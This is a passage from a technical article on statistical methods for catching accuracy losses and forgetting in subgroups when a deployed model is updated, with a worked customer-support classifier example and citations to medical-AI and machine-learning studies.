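Finding no significant fall does not show that an update is safe. Suppose a subgroup has only 100 test cases, and the new version fails six that the old version passed and passes one that the old version failed. The fall is not significant at the 5% level, but the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 10 points, so the data are compatible with serious harm.

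A better rule is to release a version only if the data rule out a loss larger than some tolerance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose overall accuracy has not changed but 4% of answers have, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. Ruling out a five-point loss with 95% confidence and 80% power then takes about 100 cases, and ruling out a two-point loss takes about 620.

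The company should set the tolerance before anyone sees the results, because good scores elsewhere make it easy to justify a release, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### Testing many subgroups

Suppose the company tests twenty independent subgroups at the 5% level and none of them has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If this happens after every update, engineers will soon start ignoring the alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each subgroup is tested at 0.25%. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, even if the subgroups overlap. However, detecting a loss of 6% with a gain of 1% then requires about 415 cases instead of 220.

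The company could also respond to a first alarm by testing that subgroup again on fresh cases. At the 5% level, the probability of two false alarms in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, again 0.25%. But with 220 cases in each test, the chance of detecting a real loss both times is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

Repeating a test over time causes the same problem. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports a simulation of a deployed risk model in which testing the accumulating data ten times, each at the 5% level, raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time lowered it to 3%.

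### Small losses that add up

Suppose the company allows each update to lower accuracy on charger complaints by up to one point. If twelve successive updates each lower it by 0.9 points, all twelve pass and the total loss is 10.8 points. Measuring each update more precisely would not prevent this, because each one is within the limit.

Medical researchers call this problem "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each newly approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the approved drugs can gradually get worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same could happen to medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only fixed algorithms, but it was considering letting companies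 update their algorithms under a plan agreed in advance.

They simulated a diagnostic program through 200 rounds of proposed updates, measuring its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than five points. Each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. The measures swapped roles with each proposal, so any two successive updates made the program worse on both.

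| What each update had to be acceptable against | Updates approved, on average | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Last approved version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| First version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every approved version | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Both measures fell by about seven points when each update was compared only with its predecessor. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss, but it failed in a second simulation, in which the proposed updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Sensitivity ended at 74.9% when updates had to match only the first version, and at 79.9% when they had to match every approved version. The first version's sensitivity was 69.7%, so a program could lose much of what it had gained and still pass.

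The strictest rule was also slower to approve good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulation under that rule, compared with 77.1% when each update only had to match the version before it. Both ended at about 80%. Feng and colleagues chose the rates of decline and assumed that patients stayed the same, so the simulations show how approval rules can fail but can't be used to estimate how often real software gets worse.

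A model updated nightly soon has too many past versions to compare each new one with all of them. One rule in the study instead keeps a benchmark version and replaces it only when a later version proves better. The company could do this for each subgroup and apply its tolerance to the total loss since the benchmark. In the example above, a test on 220 charger complaints would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the 5.4-point total loss at the sixth update, if few answers had been gained. Detecting the 0.9-point loss from a single update would take about 2,000 cases, even if only 1.5% of answers were lost and 0.6% gained.

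### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart combines evidence from many cases that would mean little individually. Factories have long used such charts to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For charger complaints with a normal error rate of 10%, the company could add 6 to a running total for each error and subtract 1 for each correct answer, never letting the total fall below zero:

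$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 6 for an error and −1 otherwise. At the normal error rate, the total falls by an average of 0.3 per case, so it stays near zero. If errors double to 20%, it rises by an average of 0.4 per case until it reaches the alarm threshold. The table gives approximate averages for two thresholds, with the total starting from zero.

| Threshold | Cases between false alarms | Delay if errors rise to 20% | Delay if errors rise to 15% |
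|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1,700 cases | 75 cases | 190 cases |
| 50 | 9,500 cases | 110 cases | 340 cases |

With the higher threshold and 100 charger complaints a day, the chart would detect a ten-point fall in about a day and a five-point fall in three or four days. For a subgroup with ten cases a day, detecting the same falls would take about 11 and 34 days. The company would also have to label every case as it arrived.

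Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, tried such charts on a simulated model that predicts blood pressure. They changed the relationship between the inputs and the outcome at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. This was one simulated series with a fairly large change, and the model stayed fixed. When a model is updated online, a chart of live cases can show that performance is falling, but not whether the cause is in the weights or in the messages.

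The engineers could instead chart a running total for the reference set, adding each update's net loss and subtracting each net gain. This total equals the best past score minus the current one, which is the forgetting measure of Chaudhry and colleagues. If the company already tracks forgetting on a fixed set, it will therefore learn nothing new from the chart.

### Tests that allow constant checking

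An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Engineers can therefore check it as often as they like and stop as soon as the answer is clear. Its intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones, so reaching a conclusion usually takes more cases than it would with a single planned test.

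In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) uses such a sequence to compare two versions of a model on live traffic. Both versions process every case, but people label only a sample of those on which the versions disagree, since the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. In replayed data with a tolerance of one point, half of the updates that lowered accuracy by at least two points triggered an alarm within 964 cases, and 98.6% did so within 5,000. None of the 2,406 streams with harmless updates triggered a false alarm. When versions disagreed on more than 1% of cases, approving a safe update took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every case.

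The method can also run a separate test for each subgroup, with the permitted error divided among the tests. But collecting 964 cases from a rare subgroup is slow. At 10,000 messages a day, it would take about ten days for charger complaints and more than three months for battery reports.

If the versions disagree on less than 1% of cases, accuracy can't have fallen by more than one point, so the method approves the update without any labels. Applied to the whole inbox, this check wouldn't protect battery reports, because the new version could get all of them wrong while changing only 0.1% of answers. Even if the company applies the check to one subgroup, it can miss a slow decline. If each update changed 0.4% of the answers on charger complaints, all for the worse, the method would approve every one, and after 25 updates accuracy would be ten points lower. Balachandran claims that dividing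 the permitted error across updates rules out bio-creep. Doing so limits the chance of a wrong verdict, but it wouldn't prevent this decline, because each update would lower accuracy by less than one point and so would be correctly approved.

Labels are even scarcer when a model adapts to unlabelled incoming data. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends sequential testing to this case, using the model's uncertainty in place of labels. That may not work well for forgotten cases, since a model can be confident and wrong. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls it an open challenge to detect gradual decline within patient subgroups from limited data.

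### When margins give an earlier warning

In the earlier example of shrinking margins, the first update lowered the average margin by 0.1 and accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. If the change in margin varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 200 cases are enough to detect the drop in average margin. Detecting the drop in accuracy would take about 1,300 cases, even if the update turned no wrong answers into right ones.

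Tracking the average margin works best when many cases shift together. If an update turns a small cluster of cases from right to wrong but slightly improves the rest, the average can rise, so it helps to track the lowest tenth of margins as well. Training can also scale all of a model's scores up or down without changing any answers, so if margins shrink by the same proportion in every subgroup, the change may be harmless.

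The log-probability of the right answer is easier to record than the margin, particularly for language models, but it leaves out the competing answers. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that an answer can go from right to wrong while the loss on that case falls. For example, the right label's probability might rise from 0.40 to 0.42 while a wrong label's rises from 0.39 to 0.45.

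A company can also use margins to decide which test cases to keep. Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping cases that are unlikely to flip, and they cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the cases that flipped. That saves money when comparing two versions. But over hundreds of updates, cases with wide margins can show a slow decline long before it causes errors, so a company that monitors margins should keep some of these cases.

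### Separating forgetting from distribution shift

The earlier comparison of a saved version with the current one is most informative when engineers test each version on both old and new cases, which gives four scores. The table shows three patterns they might find.

| Cause | Old version, old cases | New version, old cases | Old version, new cases | New version, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
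| Forgetting | 90% | 70% | 89% | 70% |
| Distribution shift | 90% | 89% | 70% | 71% |
| Adaptation with forgetting | 90% | 75% | 70% | 85% |

The difference between the two versions' scores on the old cases measures forgetting. The difference between the old version's scores on the old and new cases measures how much harder the messages have become. Adam and colleagues keep the data distribution fixed in their experiments so that they can attribute changed answers to the update.

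In the third pattern, the new version has learned to handle the new messages but has become worse at the old ones. This matters if messages like the old ones still arrive, in which case replaying some of them during training may help. With pure distribution shift, the model needs more training on the new kind of message.

Comparing the two versions takes fewer cases than comparing old messages with new ones. Both versions can answer the same messages, so about 220 cases may be enough to measure a five-point difference between them. Old and new messages are separate samples, so measuring the same difference between them takes about 680 of each. The engineers also have to select and label the new cases the same way as the old ones, or a change in method will look like a change in the messages.

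### Ageing, overuse and cost

As the company's products and rules change, some labels in the reference set become wrong, and the set lacks new kinds of message. The company can replace a fifth of the cases each year and run its saved model versions on the replacements, so that old and new scores remain comparable.

Correct labels may also arrive late. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well a model that predicts 30-day patient survival predicts survival over five days, which gives an earlier but less exact warning. A support company could count how often one team forwards a message to another, but this would miss messages that the wrong team answers without noticing the mistake.

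Frequent use makes a reference set less reliable even if no one trains on it. If engineers try thirty learning rates and release the version that scores best on the 400 battery reports, they have partly fitted the model to those reports. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, limit the problem by telling developers only whether each version passed. Even then, each result can influence what the developers try next, so twelve updates create 4,095 possible tests. A standard Bonferroni correction would allow each test an error rate of only about 0.001%. Their methods are less strict because they pass the error allowance from an approved update on to later tests and account for the similarity between successive versions.

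Reporting only pass or fail makes it hard to find out what went wrong, so the company could keep two test sets, one that engineers can study freely and another that they use only for release decisions. This doubles the number of cases needed, and rare cases take time to collect. At ten battery reports a day, collecting 800 would take 80 days.

When new messages come in, the company can save money by labelling only the cases on which two versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 7% of 1,000 new charger complaints, labelling those 70 is enough to measure the change in accuracy, though not how accurate either version is. Balachandran warns that the decision to label a case must not depend on how it turned out. If the company labels messages because customers complained about the result, its estimate will be biased.

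When labels are limited, a long list of subgroups leaves too few cases in each to reliably detect small falls. With 2,000 labels and a 5% limit on false alarms across the list, a company could test five subgroups on 400 cases each and reliably detect falls of four or five points. With twenty subgroups and 100 cases each, it could reliably detect only falls of about 16 points or more.

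## How can losses be found in subgroups nobody has defined?

Tests on a list of subgroups can't reveal a loss in a subgroup missing from the list. Suppose the classifier gets worse at dictated customer messages, which have no punctuation and many misheard words. The company has no label for dictated messages, so nobody computes accuracy on them, and tests on battery reports or Portuguese messages wouldn't show the loss.

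Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, describe the same problem in X-ray data. They call it hidden stratification, which means the data contain unrecognised subsets that can affect a model's performance. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers several visibly different kinds of tumour. They found performance differences of up to 20% between clinically important subsets. They tested fixed models, so forgetting didn't cause these differences, but their three methods for finding hidden subsets can also be used to compare versions of a model.

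### Listing, auditing and clustering

Experts can list the subsets in advance and label the test cases by subset. A radiologist did this for a model that detects hip fractures. The model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures in the test set, but only 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thighbone and 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. This depends on the experts thinking of the right subsets, and a new treatment or disease can make their list out of date.

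An audit starts from the model's errors. A radiologist reviewed a chest X-ray model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated. Auditors don't need a list of subgroups in advance, but they have to recognise a pattern in the errors, which is hard if a rare subgroup contributes only a few.

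Clustering automates the first part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, which sorts cases into k groups of similar ones, to the chest model's internal features. They then compared a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person looking through both would probably notice the difference. The method failed on X-rays of bones and joints. The model was much better at recognising abnormal images that showed metal hardware, but hardware was about equally common in the two clusters (29% and 26%).

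### How automatic discovery works

Later methods look for an error slice, a set of similar cases on which the model does clearly worse than average. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires the slice's average loss to exceed the overall average by some threshold, and the slice to be as coherent as possible. Without coherence, the set of all the model's errors would qualify, which would be uninformative. The search also needs cases that weren't used in training, because a deep network fits its training data almost perfectly and makes few informative mistakes there.

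*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) explains why a model's own features should help find undefined subgroups. If two kinds of case with the same label had identical features, the model would have to treat them identically. A difference in accuracy between them therefore means that the features separate them at least partly, and a larger difference means better separation.

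The GEORGE method compresses the features of all the cases with a given label and then clusters them. Standard clustering often missed small groups, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare subclasses on which the model did badly. GEORGE therefore divides the data more finely. It also filters out clusters that look spurious, because with too many clusters the worst one would look bad by chance.

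On four sets of images with known subclasses, the worst cluster's score was a better estimate of the worst subclass's score than the overall score was, and was off by less than half as much. If overall accuracy were 90% and accuracy on the worst subclass were 60%, accuracy on the worst cluster would typically be within 15 points of 60%. The clusters were less useful as a replacement for real labels in retraining. Retraining with extra attention to the worst cluster reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% when the researchers used the true subclasses.

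#### What DOMINO found and missed

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) evaluated a simplified version of DOMINO, another clustering method. This version combines a classifier's predictions with features from a separate, general-purpose image model, which may capture details the classifier's task doesn't require. They always set the number of groups to 15, fitted the groups on one set of images, and measured accuracy on another.

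In one test, researchers added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, so that each was linked to the disease label. They treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Dividing the images by the lines missed most of the difference in accuracy, but DOMINO found groups that matched the hidden subgroups without information about either mark. It also found a group that matched none of the subgroups the researchers had created, which may reflect some other property of the images or nothing meaningful.

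On real chest X-rays, DOMINO repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. Dividing patients by sex, age and other recorded attributes revealed no such low scores. But the groups corresponded poorly to those attributes, so the hospital would know that the model fails on certain images without having a name for them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) addresses this by explaining each group using named concepts, but leaves cases where the list of concepts is incomplete or missing to future work.

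The most extreme group came from photographs of skin lesions. It contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and accuracy on it was only 5%, so the classifier must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant. The researchers gave the classifier's predictions a large weight in the clustering, so a group could consist mostly of lesions that the classifier called malignant. Because malignant lesions are scarce in this dataset, such a group would have low accuracy almost by construction.

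### Clustering negative flips

To find forgetting, engineers can look for clusters with many negative flips instead of many errors. This excludes subgroups that the old version already handled badly. No published method seems to do exactly this, but existing methods would need only a small change to do it.

Suppose the company runs both versions on 10,000 labelled messages and finds 260 negative flips. The engineers cluster all the messages, not just the flips, because otherwise they wouldn't know how many similar messages the new version still gets right. One cluster stands out:

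| | Messages | Negative flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 120 | 40 | 33% |
| All other messages | 9,880 | 220 | 2.2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 260 | 2.6% |

If negative flips were spread evenly, the cluster would have about three. The engineers read some of its messages, and most look dictated. They should also count the positive flips. With 40 losses and 5 gains, accuracy on the cluster has fallen by 29 points. If there were 38 gains instead, accuracy would have hardly changed, and the cluster would probably consist of borderline messages with small margins.

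The choice of features affects what the engineers can find. The classifier's own features mainly separate its labels, and GEORGE clusters each label separately, so GEORGE would split the dictated messages into as many parts as there are labels. Features from a general-purpose text model are more likely to group them by style. If the engineers use the classifier's features, they should include the old version's, because the new version may no longer distinguish the messages it gets wrong.

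*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) comes close to this method for language models. For each word in a large collection of text, it combines a description of the word's context with the probability that each of two models gave the word. It then trains a network to break these descriptions into 3,000 simpler features, and keeps those on which one model clearly did better. Some features were very specific, such as "were" in "if you were". Larger models did better on archaic spelling and other unusual styles. The method also found differences between models with nearly the same average performance on the whole collection. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the groups mostly by reading them, so their results are better treated as hypotheses than as measurements.

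Running a whole test set can be expensive if each case is a long task. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied programs that use a language model to fix software bugs. They grouped similar test cases so that the old version mostly passed or mostly failed each group. After a change, they ran a few cases from each group and ranked the groups by how likely they were to have got worse. This found damaged groups sooner than testing the groups in random order, the only alternative they tried. Because the groups depend on the old version's results, the method could miss a new weakness that affects only part of a group.

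### Why a cluster needs confirming

A search through many clusters will find some that look bad by chance. If the 260 flips were scattered at random over 500 clusters of 20 messages each, the chance that at least one cluster had four or more flips would be slightly better than even. That cluster would have a flip rate of at least 20%, against an average of 2.6%. Trying several clustering methods and keeping the most striking result makes such false findings more likely.

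Chance can't plausibly explain 40 flips in 120 messages, but the true rate may be below 33%, because the engineers picked the cluster for its high rate. To confirm that the rate is higher than elsewhere, they should keep the rule that assigns messages to the cluster unchanged, collect new messages that fit it, and run both versions on them. With 60 new messages, they would expect about 1.3 negative flips at the rate seen elsewhere, and the chance of five or more would be about 1%. If the true rate in the cluster were only 15%, that chance would be about 96%.

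A confirmed cluster can be added to the list of known subgroups and given its own paired tests from then on. As with known subgroups, failing to confirm a loss doesn't show that the update is safe. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated an update that harmed one of 32 subgroups, with 512 test cases in each. A rule that blocked updates only when it detected harm released the harmful update in 99.7% of trials, while a rule that required every subgroup to pass a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%. The simulated loss was just above the permitted limit, so it was especially hard to detect.

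Small clusters are the hardest to confirm. According to *HiBug2* (2025), a model's performance on a larger slice is more likely to hold for new cases. A sample of 10,000 messages would contain only about ten battery reports, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ignored clusters of 100 cases or fewer in their search. Clustering is therefore much better suited to finding a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data than one that makes up 0.1%.

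### Predicting which cases a model will forget

If engineers could predict which cases an update will damage, they could test or replay those cases first. Before training, they can use vocabulary deficiency to roughly predict damage for a whole dataset, but not for individual cases.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, looked for patterns in past forgetting. They fine-tuned a language model separately on each of 85 tasks, then measured how much its loss had risen on each of about 140,000 documents like those from its original training. This gave a table with a row for every task and a column for every document. The simplest pattern they fitted to it was

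$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the forgetting of document j after training on task i, $\alpha_i$ describes how much damage the task does, and $\beta_j$ how fragile the document is. This alone explained more than half of the variation, so to a large extent the same documents suffered most whatever the model learned. Adding two more patterns of the same form raised the figure to at least 69%. For more recent and capable models, however, simple patterns explained less.

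Similarity between the new task and the old document barely predicted forgetting. Neither shared wording nor the dot product of their gradients had an absolute correlation with forgetting above 0.1. The gradient correlation is weaker than the first-order formula would suggest, but that formula applies to one small step, and these models trained for as many as 1,000. The researchers also compressed the gradients to save memory, which may have lost some information.

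To predict what a model would forget after learning a new task, Jin and Ren measured forgetting on just 30 examples and estimated it for the others from the effects of earlier tasks, much as a film website predicts a user's ratings from a few known ones. In one experiment, they predicted which correct answers an instruction-tuned model would lose, with an F1 score of 58 out of 100, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. On less familiar kinds of task, F1 was about 43. A method that compared the meanings of the texts scored 55 and 43, so most of this success didn't depend on the new technique.

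Replaying the documents with the highest predicted forgetting reduced forgetting on other documents significantly more than random replay in most experiments, but it brought no significant improvement on a set of public benchmarks. Each model trained on only one new task, so it's unclear whether the patterns would stay the same over hundreds of successive updates. A company could find out by recording which reference cases each nightly update damages. If the same cases keep reappearing, they would be good candidates for replay, and what they have in common might reveal an undefined subgroup.

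#### Bounds on forgetting

In a 2026 successor, Su and Zhang tried to bound each fact's risk of being forgotten instead of ranking the facts. They measured each fact's margin and its sensitivity during a practice run of the planned training, then used these measurements to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the model would forget the fact. They certified the fact as safe if the limit was below 5%.

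A simplified calculation certified most facts by assuming that their sensitivity to weight changes stayed constant. But some certified facts were forgotten too often in 14 of 112 conditions, each a different combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. The complete calculation allowed sensitivity to change, and its certificates held in all 112 conditions. It certifies fewer facts, and most uncertified facts also survive, so a missing certificate is only weak evidence that a fact will be forgotten. The computation needed for the measurements grows with the square of the number of training steps.

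### Replaying damaged cases

*An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) describes mix-cd, a method that estimates "collateral damage" during training. For a classifier, this means negative flips on the old training data. Checking all the old data after every round would take a lot of computation, so mix-cd sorts it into bins, for example by language or by the old model's loss, and counts the flips in each bin among the cases it replays. Training computes the model's answers to these cases anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

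If $n_k$ is the number of cases replayed so far from bin k, $u_k$ the number of flips among them, and $P_k$ the bin's share of the old data, then

$$\text{share of replay for bin } k \;\propto\; \frac{u_k}{n_k}\,P_k$$

In the worked example, the dictated messages are 1.2% of all messages but account for 40 of the 260 flips. If they had their own bin and mix-cd estimated the rates correctly, they would make up about 15% of the replay instead of 1.2%.

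Bai and colleagues tested this on three models. The first classified the relationship between two sentences and was then trained to do so for scientific statements. The second moved from general to biomedical questions, and the third could translate 50 languages into English and then learned Danish. In all three, mix-cd balanced old and new performance better than random replay did with the same amount of computing. At least twice as many of the cases it replayed were damaged ones, compared with random replay. Methods that used computing time to choose cases individually did no better than random replay, because they had less time left for training.

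The bins can also be k-means clusters of the old model's features, which worked about as well as natural categories in another experiment. This suggests that mix-cd could protect subgroups that nobody has defined, but Bai and colleagues say that its effect on minority groups needs further study.

The mix-cd method learns about rare bins very slowly. If a company replays 100 old messages per round and battery reports make up 0.1% of the old data, mix-cd would at first replay about one battery report every ten rounds. In the published algorithm, a bin gets a damage estimate of zero if none of its replayed cases has flipped, and it is then never replayed again. If a third of battery reports were damaged, the first one replayed would be undamaged two times out of three, and the whole bin would then lose its protection. Guaranteeing every bin a small minimum share of the replays would prevent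 this.

### Comparing versions without labels

Two versions of a model can be compared on unlabelled messages, which allows much larger samples. At 10,000 messages a day, a month's traffic contains about 300 battery reports, compared with ten in the labelled sample.

Suppose the launch version labels 300 of the month's messages as battery reports, 240 of them correctly, and the current version gives 130 of those 300 a different label. These changes affect only 0.04% of all messages, so the overall rate of disagreement would not reveal them. A table of old labels against new ones would show that 43% of the messages originally labeled as battery reports had changed label. Engineers can also cluster the disagreements, as they would negative flips (messages that only the old version labels correctly), to look for subgroups that span several labels.

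But disagreement alone doesn't show which version is right. A changed answer can be a negative flip, a positive flip or one mistake in place of another. Of the 130 changed messages, 102 might be battery reports that the classifier has forgotten how to recognise, and the other 28 might be refund requests that it now labels correctly. Or it might have corrected 60 mistakes and lost 70 real reports. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) treats forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, and by that definition even a correction could count as forgetting. People still have to label some of the disagreements, but checking 50 of the 130 would give a good idea of how many were losses.

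Agreement can also mislead. If both versions wrongly send a battery report to the refunds queue, the comparison finds no difference, so it misses a weakness the model already had at launch. It also misses old answers that have become wrong because the company changed its rules.

### Cases that remain invisible

All of these methods need examples of the cases the model has forgotten. Suppose one message in a million reports a leaking battery that gives off fumes. A month's 300,000 messages would have a 74% chance of containing no such report. To expect 20 reports, enough for a small cluster, the company would need to collect and keep 20 million messages, which is more than five years of traffic.

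Other cases never reach the logs, because customers whose messages are repeatedly misrouted may give up and phone instead. Others are logged as successes because the wrong team closed them without noticing the mistake.

Engineers can write artificial messages to fill some of these gaps, and a language model could help them produce many variants. These messages would still cover only situations that someone thought of or the model generated, and real customers might describe a leaking battery quite differently.
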